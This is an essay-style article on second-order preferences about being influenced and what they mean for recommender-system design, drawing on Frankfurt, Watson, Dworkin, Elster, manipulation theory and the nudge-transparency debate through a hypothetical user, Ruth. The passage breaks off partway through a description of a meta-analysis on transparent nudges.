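# Respecting users' preferences about how they are allowed to be influenced

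## What it means to have a preference about being influenced

A first-order preference is liking or wanting one thing more than another, such as short clips over long articles. People also have second-order preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences or about how other people and machines learn, use or change them. For example, a reader may welcome a friend's book suggestions but resent a salesman's, or wish that she liked poetry more. Philosophers have long drawn this distinction. It now matters in practice because software chooses much of what people watch and read, mostly based on what they watched and read before.

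*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook, and illustrates it with a user who removes "Reality TV" from a list of interests and adds "Painting". We can call this user Ruth and imagine that she watches reality TV most evenings, so her feed keeps offering more of it. She would like to take up painting, but the feed hardly ever shows it to her because she has never watched anything about it. The feed predicts what she will watch quite well, but it has no record that she would rather spend some of her evenings differently.

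### How a recommender system works

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a user from a large pool. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides the work into four stages. In moderation, the platform removes items that break its rules. Candidate generation then narrows the pool, which can hold billions of items, to a shortlist, using rough methods that take little computing power. Ranking gives each candidate a numeric score meant to capture the value of showing it to this user at this moment. Re-ranking adjusts the order for other reasons, such as to stop one creator from filling the screen.

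The score depends largely on engagement signals, which are recorded behaviours, such as watch time or likes, that a system treats as evidence of preference. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, written by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains why platforms rely on them. A company may care about advertising revenue or whether people come back, but nobody has a good way to connect the choice of a single post to these long-term results. Platforms can, however, immediately record what a user does with each post. YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them until 2012, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails, and then switched to expected watch time. Facebook uses a weighted average of likes, reactions, comments and reshares.

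The system uses these signals to infer a profile of a person, which is distinct from what the person told it. Much of the evidence concerns other people. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) compares the reasoning to an actuary's. If users who share a property engaged with a type of content, another user with that property probably will too. Ruth gets a new dating show because people who finished the same clips as she did went on to finish that show. The shared property need not correspond to any group she would recognise. Brown suggests that having recently bought a novelty sweater might affect recommendations more than age or gender. The profile also need not contain the words "reality TV". As Guo and colleagues observe, modern recommenders learn detailed preferences but store them in forms that people cannot inspect or change.

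### What people do and what they say they want

Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from a choice. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked or when giving an instruction. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, criticise both as evidence of what people want. People misreport their preferences, and the wording of a question can change their answers. Choices mislead because people act with limited time and knowledge. In a feed, users also can't reveal a taste for something they are never shown, such as watercolour lessons.

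A deeper difficulty is that an observer who sees only behaviour cannot work out both what an agent prefers and how rationally it acts without adding normative assumptions. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed this formally, and Franklin and colleagues cite their result. For example, a woman who spends an evening watching reality TV may prefer to do that, or she may prefer to paint but fail to get up from the sofa. Recording another hundred evenings would not settle which is true, because the observer would still need an assumption about how far her behaviour expresses her preferences.

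Brown shows that a single observation of behaviour reveals little about a person's preferences. If someone scrolls past one video and stops for twelve seconds at the next, she may enjoy videos like the second and want more of them. It may also have caught her eye without her preferring either one. She may think it a waste of time and would rather have watched the first, or something else entirely. She may have hated it and watched anyway, or not watched at all because her spouse had started talking to her. The system records twelve seconds in every case. Brown concludes that recommenders that rely primarily on behaviour cannot track second-order preferences, and so frustrate them by design.

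Evidence from working systems supports the first half of the complaint, that behaviour is a noisy guide even to plain likes and dislikes. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes surveys in the company's video feed that asked viewers how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. When the company's earlier rules for guessing interest marked a video as a match, the viewer agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this precision to 63.2%.

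Another gap, in news, is between what people say they want and what they engage with. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adult social media users, found that source quality made no clear difference to how much participants engaged. Yet when they allocated coins among sources to express what they wanted, they gave significantly more to the high-quality ones. Feeds built from these stated preferences differed from the engagement-maximizing feed even more than a random feed did.

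Asking users is therefore informative, but what it reveals depends heavily on the question. Ruth could truthfully give a dating show five out of five for matching her interests. Meta's survey would then measure her first-order preference more accurately than her watch time did, but the feed would still not reflect her wish to have other interests.

### Kinds of second-order preference

The vocabulary for preferences about being influenced comes largely from two short 2022 papers with overlapping authors. Franklin and colleagues deliberately define preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking for something, including another preference. A meta-preference is a preference about having a preference, such as wishing one did not enjoy gossip videos. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge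 of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) cross-tabulates preferences and meta-preferences.

| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes having this attitude** | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| **Dislikes having this attitude** | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Reality TV is a guilty pleasure for Ruth if she enjoys it and wishes she didn't. It is a righteous pleasure for her neighbour, who watches the same programmes and is glad to enjoy them. Someone who dislikes exercise and dislikes that about himself has a guilty hatred, and someone who cannot stand celebrity gossip and is pleased about it has a righteous hatred. Engagement signals can at best show whether people like or dislike something, not whether they are glad that they do, since Ruth and her neighbour may produce identical watch histories.

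Ashton and Franklin go on to separate out preferences about the future. A conative preference is a preference about what one will like later on. Their example is that one of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes to like them more, out of a feeling of missing out on a whole cuisine. (The word has a broader sense in philosophy, where "conative" describes any mental state that aims to change the world rather than describe it, and Franklin and colleagues use it that way.)

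Ashton and Franklin admit that the difference between a meta-preference and a conative preference looks slight, but a person can have one without the other. Having a guilty pleasure does not imply wanting to be rid of it. Ruth may feel guilty about liking dating shows and still hope to watch them with her sister in twenty years. A feed that gradually weaned her off them would satisfy her meta-preference but go against her conative preference. Conversely, a person can want to acquire a taste for mushrooms without feeling guilty about not having it yet.

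Ruth's wish about painting is partly an ordinary first-order want, to paint. It is also partly conative if she hopes to come to prefer an evening of painting to an evening of television. Ashton and Franklin identify two ways a recommender can do harm where conative preferences are concerned. It can cause a change that the person did not want, or it can hinder a change that she did want, which can trap her in tastes she hopes to leave behind. A feed that only repeats what Ruth already watches could do the second kind of harm without altering her tastes.

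Both papers add preference-change preferences, which are preferences about what is allowed to change one's preferences. Suppose Ruth does come to love painting. A friend might have taken her to a class every week, or a company might have found that art supplies sell well to people like her and quietly rearranged her feed for six months. Her taste might be the same and her conative preference would be satisfied either way, but she could reasonably object to the company's influence. Franklin and colleagues count learning and deliberate work on one's own character as acceptable causes, and manipulation and induced addiction as unacceptable ones.

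None of this shows that a second-order preference should always win over a conflicting first-order one. Brown, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's theory of the will, treats the desires a person reflectively endorses as the better guide to who she is. His example is a lawyer who took up the profession to please her parents and goes to the office every day, but would truly like to be a painter. Franklin and colleagues are more cautious. They write that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strongly held first-order preference, and they point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. On this account, the view that calm reflection reveals what someone really wants is itself a meta-preference, and not everybody shares it. Ruth's faint embarrassment about an hour she thoroughly enjoys is a poor reason for a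 designer to take the hour away.

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this conflict directly in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They had 898 people rate posts of news articles on how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They used these ratings to train models to predict both kinds of preference from a person's reactions to other posts. They then recommended a single article to each of 6,488 new participants, choosing it by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference or at random. When the two models picked different articles, 52% of people offered the actual-preference article chose to read it, compared with 40% of those offered the ideal-preference article. People who read the actual-preference article also enjoyed it more (4.02 against 3.52 on a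 seven-point scale). But people who read the ideal-preference article felt better off for it (3.91 against 3.20) and thought their time was better spent (4.26 against 3.87).

This qualifies Brown's claim that behaviour cannot disclose second-order preferences, because the models did predict strangers' ideals from their reactions to other articles. But the researchers first had to ask several hundred people what their ideals were, and the reactions included saving an article to read later, which is closer to a declaration than a twelve-second pause. The benefits are also modest and come from one article in one sitting, so they do not show how anybody would feel after a year of such a feed. And a low "ideal" score for a dating show would not show whether Ruth wants to lose her taste for it, or whose help she would accept in losing it.

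### What such a preference can be about

A person can be relaxed about one aspect of influence and strict about another. Four aspects matter most for the design of feeds and assistants: what a system infers about her, who may use the inference, how the system influences her, and how much it may change her tastes.

People can care about what a system infers about them, regardless of how the inference is used. Ruth may not mind software concluding that she likes dating shows, but mind very much if it concludes that she is lonely. Brown discusses a leaked Facebook strategy document according to which the company could work out from posts, pictures and activity when young people felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Some people welcome intimate inferences. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian or bisexual characters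 and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". Someone else might not want any company's software to make inferences about their sexuality. Explaining how a system works in general does little to satisfy these preferences. X published the source code of its For You feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), but the code describes how the system treats everyone, so a user would not find in it what the system has concluded about her.

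People can have preferences about who uses an inference about them and for what purpose. Ruth might be delighted if the feed used her new interest in painting to find her lessons, but annoyed if a shop used it to sell her an easel. The Facebook document is a more serious example. Knowing that a teenager feels worthless could help someone to offer support, but Brown reports a worry that the company could target advertisements at young people in that state, in the hope that their insecurity would make them click.

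Preference-change preferences cover how a system influences someone. A person may accept argument and information but object to endless repetition, or to a feed ordered to exploit a weak moment. Many people object in particular to influence they cannot notice. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that subliminal methods interfere with autonomy because they leave people unable to understand why they have their preferences. It is disputed whether telling people about an influence removes the objection. Ashton and Franklin think that someone can be manipulated while fully aware of it.

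*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes people as holding preferences in layers: immediate wants, practical goals, longer commitments that form part of an identity, and abstract values. It uses "meta-preference" more broadly than Ashton and Franklin do, for limits on how a system may change a person over time, including how much it may shift her preferences or beliefs. If preferences are layered, the depth of a change matters as well as its size. Ruth might happily let a feed replace one dating show with another, want some say before it changed how she spends her evenings, and refuse to let it change her idea of a life well spent. Kanwal and Tran consider it implausible to aim for no influence at all, since any system that structures what people see makes some things easier to want than others.

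### Between silent adaptation and manual adjustment

Personalization is any tailoring of what a system shows or says to a particular person. It ranges from silent adaptation, in which the system responds to observed behaviour without asking or telling the user, to manual adjustment, which the user makes deliberately through switches, topics, sliders or written requests. Ruth's feed has so far used silent adaptation. Most products combine the two.

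Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023) announced "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons, which combine a deliberate request from the user with decisions by the system. Pressing one temporarily raises or lowers the ranking score of a video and others like it, but the system decides which videos count as similar and when the effect wears off. The survey model from 2026 combines user input and system inference differently. Meta asks a random selection of viewers for their opinion and uses the answers to predict what everyone else would have said, so a viewer who has never seen a survey still gets a feed shaped by other people's replies. The editable list on which Ruth suppresses reality TV is also a mixture, because the system drafts the entries and the user corrects them. Guo and colleagues therefore treat whether her history supports an entry and whether she endorses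 it as separate questions.

Users can also send deliberate signals through ordinary behaviour. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Researchers usually divide feedback into explicit (ratings, "Not interested" buttons) and implicit (clicks, viewing time). Based on the interviews, Li and colleagues split implicit feedback in two, according to whether the user intends the system to notice it. Their introductory example is a student with repetitive feeds who skips quickly past videos she would normally enjoy, hoping to be offered something different. Users sent these deliberate signals particularly when they wanted more variety or more relevant recommendations.

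*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) supports the interviews with an experiment. Participants received different descriptions of how an algorithm learned their preferences, while the algorithm itself stayed the same. Their engagement changed substantially with the description and also depended on whether they believed their behaviour would affect later recommendations. Revealed preferences on a platform thus partly reflect users' beliefs about how the platform works, which may be wrong.

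Ruth could act on her second-order preference without a settings page by skipping the dating shows, but this is an awkward method. She has to give up a programme she would have enjoyed, and she cannot tell whether the system has interpreted the skip as a request for painting, a passing mood or a sudden dislike of one presenter. A written instruction would be clearer, but it takes effort, and Brown notes from earlier research that many users see no value in the controls platforms now give them. Some may have given up on controls that seemed to do nothing. Others may prefer a feed that infers what they want, which is also a preference about the means of influence.

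## Why a person's say over influence carries moral weight

Many preferences place no duty on anyone else. Ruth may wish her neighbours had better taste in music, but they do not wrong her by liking what they like. So a designer is not obliged to respect people's preferences about how software influences them merely because they have those preferences. The best-known arguments for respecting such preferences start from the idea that a person governs her own life partly through her attitudes to her own desires.

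### Frankfurt and Dworkin on governing oneself

Brown takes his account of the will from Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which Gary Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act. A person has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be her will, which is more demanding than wanting to have the desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand it, but has no wish to take the drug. Similarly, a feed full of watercolour videos might strengthen Ruth's desire to paint but keep her on the sofa watching them, in which case the desire still wouldn't be her will.

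Frankfurt's main example compares three people addicted to the same drug, each with a craving too strong to resist. Their drug purchases would look the same, but their attitudes to the addiction differ. One hates his addiction and struggles against it, but always fails. Another, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which of his desires wins. The third is delighted to be addicted and would try to revive the craving if it faded. The unwilling addict can truthfully say that he takes the drug against his will, because he sides with his desire to abstain. The willing addict takes it freely, although he could not have stopped, because he wants the craving to move him.

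Frankfurt was writing about freedom, not what people owe each other, so a duty for designers requires the added premise that people should not make it harder for others to have the will they want. A feed ranked purely by watch time responds to whichever desire wins, so it treats every user as if she were a wanton. If the added premise is right, the designer owes Ruth some way to indicate which desire she wants to win, and should not strengthen the other one. A lucky guess would not be enough, because Frankfurt thinks people also feel a lack of freedom when they realise that their will matches their wishes only by chance. If engineers changed the ranking formula for their own reasons and Ruth's feed filled with painting lessons, she might be pleased, but she would have no more control than before.

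Gerald Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) describes autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, citing Dworkin, explains that people can show this kind of autonomy in any aspect of their lives, not only in moral decisions. That would include how they spend an evening.

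Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes a formulation in which Dworkin sets two conditions for autonomy. Authenticity requires a person to identify with her desires, beliefs and values after critical reflection. Procedural independence requires that nothing has influenced this identification in a way that makes it alien to her. The first condition suggests that a designer owes Ruth information, because she cannot endorse or reject an interest if she does not know that the system has attributed it to her. The second suggests that the designer should also leave her reflection alone. A company that showed her cheerful articles about binge-watching whenever she looked for the setting to reduce it would interfere with her judgement about her desires as well as the desires themselves.

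*Constructing the Inner Citadel*, a survey of work on autonomy, helps explain why these are duties. It distinguishes autonomy as a psychological condition from autonomy as a right against attempts to disrupt that condition. Brainwashing violates the right by interfering with the victim's ability to evaluate her own desires and choices. Someone can sometimes violate the right while leaving that ability intact. An attempt to wear down Ruth's resolve could therefore wrong her even if it failed.

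### Why should a higher-order desire have authority?

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argued that Frankfurt was wrong to give higher-order desires special authority. Suppose Ruth wants to watch a dating show, wants to paint, and wants the desire to paint to win. For Watson, she has three competing desires instead of two. Nothing about the third makes it more truly hers, and she might care as little about whether it wins as a wanton cares about which of his ordinary desires wins.

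Adding another level does not help, because if Ruth's wish needs the support of a wish to have that wish, the new one needs support as well, and so on without end. Frankfurt anticipated this. He remarked that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" stop people from forming ever higher-order desires. His more serious answer was that a decisive commitment settles the question at every level at once. A man who wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work need not ask whether he wants to want that. Watson found this answer arbitrary. He argued that a desire would then get its authority from commitment rather than from its level, and that people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

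Philosophers have kept looking for a better way to end the regress. T. M. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's later articles asked whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of her attitudes, and that his focus shifted from the conditions for moral appraisal towards an ideal of psychic health. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes structural replies, including Frankfurt's, from procedural ones such as Dworkin's, and finds difficulties in both.

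Watson proposes distinguishing desiring from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and aims that she would say, in a calm and honest moment, define a good and defensible life. On this view, Ruth's wish about painting matters because she judges painting worth doing, and her wish to want it follows from that judgement. In the lecture notes *Free Will XII*, Holton mentions that the two accounts could be brought closer by David Lewis's view that valuing something is wanting to want it.

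Given this distinction, a designer should be careful with expressions of guilt. In Watson's example, someone raised to think that divorce is always wrong still feels averse to it after she no longer sees any reason to stay married. Her aversion can be as much at odds with her considered judgement as any craving. Ruth's embarrassment about dating shows might likewise come from her parents, even though she thinks the shows are a fine way to spend an hour. Watson also doesn't rank reason above enjoyment. He notes that people value eating partly because they get hungry, and would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules replaced food.

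Watson's objection has less force against preference-change preferences, which concern what may cause a change in one's tastes. When Ruth is torn between television and painting, someone has to work out which desire represents her. But she may have no inner conflict when she tells a company not to use her loneliness to choose her videos. She is making a demand about how someone else may treat her. People generally give such demands weight without checking whether they come from a higher-order desire, as when someone asks not to be photographed. The right described in *Constructing the Inner Citadel* supports this practice better than Frankfurt's hierarchy does. It also suggests that a designer has a stronger duty to obey Ruth's limits on the company's conduct than to take sides among her desires.

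### Coming to approve of what one is stuck with

Even a calm and sincere endorsement may reflect a lack of alternatives. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He calls preferences adaptive when people adjust what they want to what they can get without realising it. He contrasts this with character planning, in which someone deliberately trains herself to want what is within reach.

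Ruth's feed could produce an adaptive preference without any attempt to persuade her. After two years of hardly ever seeing a painting in it, she might conclude that she is not an artistic person and feel content about it. Her second-order preference would then match her viewing history. Preferences about being profiled can adapt in the same way. The researchers Nora Draper and Joseph Turow call it "digital resignation" when people accept data collection because they feel powerless to stop it. Some users who say they don't mind being profiled may say so because objecting has never worked.

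But almost everybody's tastes have adjusted to circumstances, and an adjusted taste can still be worth respecting. A woman who took up walking because her town had no swimming pool may now truly prefer walking. Designers could also use this argument to dismiss any contented user whose preferences they disliked. Elster offers a more modest test. If a person is free to do otherwise, necessity cannot be what shaped her want. A designer can therefore make the missing option available and see whether the contentment lasts. If Ruth regularly saw painting lessons and could turn off profiling, but still chose dating shows and left profiling on, we would have much less reason to doubt her. Adaptation therefore gives a designer a reason to widen people's options, but only a weak reason to overrule their choices.

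### When a system changes the second-order preference first

The problem is worse if a system deliberately produces the endorsement. Ashton and Franklin argue that recommenders should learn and obey people's meta-preferences, but they concede that this would not end manipulation. A recommender could try to change someone's meta-preferences first, then change her ordinary preferences with her approval. They do not know how easy this would be. They describe meta-preferences as more stable than preferences. For example, passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat now without changing her wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change that wish. This stability makes the strategy harder, but a feed can influence a person every day for years.

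Suppose Ruth's feed includes short, funny videos about how exhausting self-improvement is and how pretentious amateur painters are. The company chose them because people who watch them later turn off their viewing limits. After six months, Ruth no longer wishes she liked painting. She removes it from her list of interests and asks for more dating shows. The system recommends them, and from then on she sincerely approves of every recommendation.

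*It's Easy Being Free* considers someone whose will conflicts with her second-order volitions, meaning her wishes about what her will should be, and who could bring her will into line through therapy. But a system can also remove such a conflict by changing those wishes. Ruth would then want the will she already has, which is to watch television every night, and Frankfurt's original account gives no ground for calling her less free than before. Watson raised this kind of objection in his introduction to *Free Will*, where he asked whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people to love their lot, might have effective second-order volitions. He thought brainwashing and indoctrination needed a different treatment from compulsive desire, and admitted in a footnote that the objection applied equally to his own theory. Conditioning can also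 shape a person's values, and she can still state them calmly and honestly.

Frankfurt considered a person whom someone else had deliberately made into a willing addict. He held that the addict and the manipulator may both be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who each flick a switch for the same light at the same moment are each fully responsible for its going on. Applied to feeds, this means that Ruth's approval would not reduce the company's responsibility for what it did to her. But it doesn't explain what the company did wrong, since Frankfurt's account places no limits on where a second-order volition comes from.

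Historical conditions on autonomy are meant to fill this gap by making a person's autonomy depend on how her attitudes arose as well as on how they fit together now. Dworkin's procedural independence is one such condition. John Christman proposed another, which requires that the person would not have resisted the process that formed her desire if she had paid attention to it. Both distinguish Ruth from a neighbour who holds the same views about painting because she tried it for a year and was bored.

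But it is hard to say which histories disqualify an attitude. Everyone gets second-order preferences from parents, friends and books, often without noticing, so an outside cause alone cannot make an attitude alien. Vice argues that some people meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still lack autonomy. The test is also circular when it relies on the person's own judgement of her history. If the company shows Ruth the whole record, she might say she is grateful to have stopped worrying, but she would be judging by the standards the videos gave her.

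One response is to ask what influences Ruth would have accepted before the change. This blocks the company's strategy, but it also lets her past self veto later changes, and many people are glad to have changed in ways they would once have refused, for example by losing a prejudice. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* argues instead that self-government depends on a capacity for good government, including substantive rational abilities. On this view, someone who could no longer see any reason against the feed would be less autonomous, however she came to be that way. But somebody then has to decide what counts as good judgement, and a company that does so for its users gains even more influence over them.

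Historical conditions therefore give no general test of whose preferences are authentic, and they work better as rules for the designer. We may never be able to tell whether Ruth's new contentment is really hers, but the company knows why it selected the videos. It can adopt a rule against choosing material to make people approve of the system or relax their own limits. This rule does not cover unintended changes, which a system trained to keep people watching might also cause. Preventing those requires limits built into the system itself.

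### Hidden influence, unequal power and welfare

Ashton and Franklin agree with Claire Benn and Seth Lazar (2022) that awareness does not rule out manipulation. They reject the view of Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), who define manipulation as hidden influence.

Susser and colleagues compare manipulation with persuasion and coercion. A car dealer who offers her staff overtime pay, or argues that they'll earn more by staying late, leaves the choice to them. If she threatens them with a gun, they have only one acceptable option, but they understand their situation and decide to comply. A manipulator influences a person's decision without their knowledge, usually by exploiting a weakness in how people decide. Uber, for example, reportedly told drivers who tried to log off that they were only $10 away from earning $330. Drivers could see the message, but might not have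 realised that the figure was an arbitrary target that exploited people's attachment to goals.

Hidden influence can harm someone even when it leads her to a better decision. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who loves martinis but agrees that she should not drink tonight. If friends parade martinis in front of her, they are tempting her openly, which is not manipulation. But suppose other friends know she worries about her weight and post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. She stays sober, as she thinks she should, but they have manipulated her, because their plan shaped her decision without her knowledge. The harm is to her authorship of her own choices, so Susser and colleagues hold that someone can be manipulated even if she would have done the same thing anyway.

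This argument strongly supports a wish not to be steered in secret, but it gives little support to a wish to be protected from open temptation. If Ruth asks the feed to stop offering dating shows after ten o'clock and it keeps offering them, the offers aren't hidden, so her complaint needs another basis, such as her right to set limits on how the company treats her.

Benn and Lazar deny that manipulation must be secret, because many human weaknesses can be exploited just as well when people know about them. In their view, changing someone's behaviour by undermining her ability to choose in line with her goals is manipulation, for instance when it exploits her emotions or passing whims. They think this wrongs her in two ways, by interfering with her will and by treating her as a subordinate.

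But they doubt that targeted advertising usually does serious harm to any one person, because it seldom changes an individual's behaviour and the stakes are often low. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* similarly disputes the claim that people have little or no control over such influence, citing evidence on targeted advertising and how people control their attention. These judgements are about advertisements and feeds, and may not apply to a more persuasive system.

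Benn and Lazar are more worried about scale. They use "stochastic manipulation" for influence that has a small chance of changing any one person's behaviour but reliably shifts a group. Moving a fraction of a percentage point of voters can decide an election, so whoever controls the system has power over a whole population. Each user's consent does little to make that power legitimate, because its effects also reach other people. Benn and Lazar see the industry's language of individual choice as part of the problem, since it leaves people to deal with powerful companies one at a time. If they are right, giving every user perfect settings would still leave an important objection unanswered. But they offer no easy alternative. Companies would need even more power to correct people's information diets for the public good, and Benn and Lazar are no more comfortable giving that power to governments.

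On a welfare view, influence is acceptable when it makes people's lives go better, and a user's wishes about it matter only as evidence of what is good for her. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin describes the idea that competent adults have a right to autonomy as familiar. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he considers an "evidentiary" justification for respecting their decisions, that people generally know their own interests best. He rejects it as incomplete because we also respect choices people make against their own interests, such as smoking.

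The evidential view fits some of the data. Khambatta and colleagues found that readers felt better off with articles matched to their stated ideals, so asking people about their ideals can reveal something about their welfare that their clicks don't. But on this view, a company that could predict Ruth's wellbeing better than she could would have no reason to consult her. Scanlon, in his lecture *The Significance of Choice*, gives another reason to value choice. He wants to choose the furniture for his own flat, even though a decorator might do it better, because he wants it to reflect his own taste. A defender of the welfare view can reply that making such choices is itself part of a good life. That gives Ruth's say some value of its own, although a large enough benefit could still outweigh it.

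### Cases that divide the views

Suppose again that a company quietly rearranges Ruth's feed until she loves painting, but this time it does so because it has worked out that she hopes to love it. On a welfare view, this may be an excellent result. Susser and colleagues would call it manipulation, since it closely resembles the case of the friends who post about calories. Under Gerald Dworkin's condition, the answer depends on whether the secrecy interfered with her reflection or only gave her more to reflect on. The company could easily have avoided most of this disagreement by asking her first. If it didn't ask because she might refuse, that suggests it knew the change needed her permission.

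Suppose Ruth asks for the most absorbing feed possible. She has read about how such feeds work, has a free fortnight, and wants to lose herself in it. On Frankfurt's account she resembles the willing addict, and watches freely even if she soon finds it hard to stop. Susser and colleagues would find little to object to as long as she understands the methods, because nothing is hidden from her. Under Benn and Lazar's definition, the feed could still be manipulative if it works by defeating her ability to pursue her goals, but being absorbed is her goal for the fortnight. They also doubt that addictive platforms are much more manipulative than video games. They would have more reason to worry about a company that held such power over millions of people than about Ruth's request. A defender of the welfare view would want to know how the fortnight affects her sleep and friendships, and might refuse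 or limit the request.

Gerald Dworkin's emphasis on capacity suggests granting Ruth's request only if she can easily end the arrangement and the system will not try to talk her out of ending it. She can exercise her autonomy by choosing to be absorbed, but a feed that left her unable to reconsider would take away the capacity that gave her request its weight. Watson points out that a desire can temporarily affect what a person judges worthwhile, so if Ruth asks at midnight, halfway through a series, the designer has a reason to check with her again in the morning.

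## Whether disclosing an influence makes it acceptable

If the company had told Ruth that it was steering her towards painting, she could not complain that it had acted behind her back, but she might still have other complaints. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have argued for nearly twenty years about how much disclosure achieves, mostly in a debate about nudges. A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that predictably alters choices, without removing any option or greatly changing its cost. A school cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level near the start of the line nudges students towards it, but they can still take a cream puff.

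### Better off by whose judgement?

The debate grew rapidly from 2008, when the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended "libertarian paternalism" in *Nudge*. People stay free to choose, but whoever arranges the options, the "choice architect", nudges them towards what is good for them. To stop choice architects from imposing their own tastes, Thaler and Sunstein require nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

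Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, applies this standard to a series of invented people. Luke has heart disease and forgets his pills, so he is glad when his doctor texts him reminders. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and quits after the government puts graphic images on cigarette packets. Sunstein describes someone like Ted as both a planner with second-order preferences and a doer with first-order ones, and the nudge helps the planner. He thinks such cases are common. When he asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issues, 70% said they did.

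The standard gives less guidance when the nudge creates the preference. Sunstein imagines Mary, who is enrolled by default in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and does not want to switch, but she would have liked the expensive plan instead if that had been the default. Either default makes her better off in her own judgement, so the standard gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Sunstein suggests investigating people's welfare directly, or finding out what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, replies that *Nudge* switches between two readings of the standard and would have been less persuasive if it had kept to either. By Sunstein's account, one reading covers only people with self-control problems, which Sugden thinks few people admit to. The other appeals to "latent" preferences,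 which Sugden considers plainly paternalistic.

Mary's situation may be unusual for a pension or a health plan, but it is common for a feed. Ruth might be content with dating shows after two years of dating shows, and with painting after two years of painting, so the company could not use her approval afterwards to decide which feed to give her. It would have to find out what she wanted beforehand, including whether she wanted the company to change her tastes at all.

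### Disclosing a method and revealing each use of it

Thaler and Sunstein adopt a publicity principle from the philosopher John Rawls. It rules out any policy that a government would be unable or unwilling to justify publicly. It doesn't require officials to tell each person about each nudge, so a cafeteria manager could satisfy it without putting up a sign.

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, asks why Thaler and Sunstein accept a cafeteria that arranges food to encourage healthy choices but reject subliminal images. He imagines a government that splices subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme popular with people who eat badly. Thaler and Sunstein would object even if the government had announced that it would use subliminal images, so a general announcement cannot be what makes the cafeteria acceptable.

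Bovens therefore distinguishes two kinds of openness. A government has "type interference transparency" if it says which kinds of psychological mechanism it uses. It has "token interference transparency" if people can recognise each use when they encounter it. At its fullest, token transparency would require a billboard beside the food explaining that the healthy snacks come first because people tend to take what they see first. Bovens doubts this would be practical, because he thinks such techniques "work best in the dark". He settles for a weaker condition, that a watchful person could in principle notice each nudge and work out its purpose. Subliminal images fail this condition because viewers cannot see them without special equipment, whereas students can see that the fruit is at the front. Bovens wants ordinary people, as well as expert watchdogs, to be able to detect and understand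 nudges, because a minority may not want to be nudged even if the majority votes for a government that nudges.

Even the weaker condition is hard for feeds to meet. When X published its source code, it gave people type transparency at best. Ruth can see that a watercolour lesson is at the top of her feed, but she can't see which videos it displaced, or whether the system chose it because she wants to paint or because an art shop wants customers. Watching her feed closely wouldn't tell her, and neither would comparing it with her neighbour's, because two people's feeds differ for many reasons. Only the company has the information she needs.

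De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that transparency is at best weakly connected to people's ability to resist a nudge, even though helping people resist might be the main reason to want it. A student who dislikes fruit can easily walk past it without knowing why it is at the front. Knowing about an influence also doesn't always make it easy to resist, as Benn and Lazar argued about manipulation. If De Marco and Douglas are right, people who can already resist an influence may still have a reason to want to know about it.

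### Do nudges still work when people know about them?

If nudges worked best when people weren't told about them, choice architects who disclosed them would have to accept weaker results. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, tested this by combining 117 effect sizes from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. They included only experiments that compared a nudge with the same nudge plus a message disclosing something about it. In a typical experiment, everyone sees a form with one option already selected, and some people also see a note explaining that the preselection may influence them.

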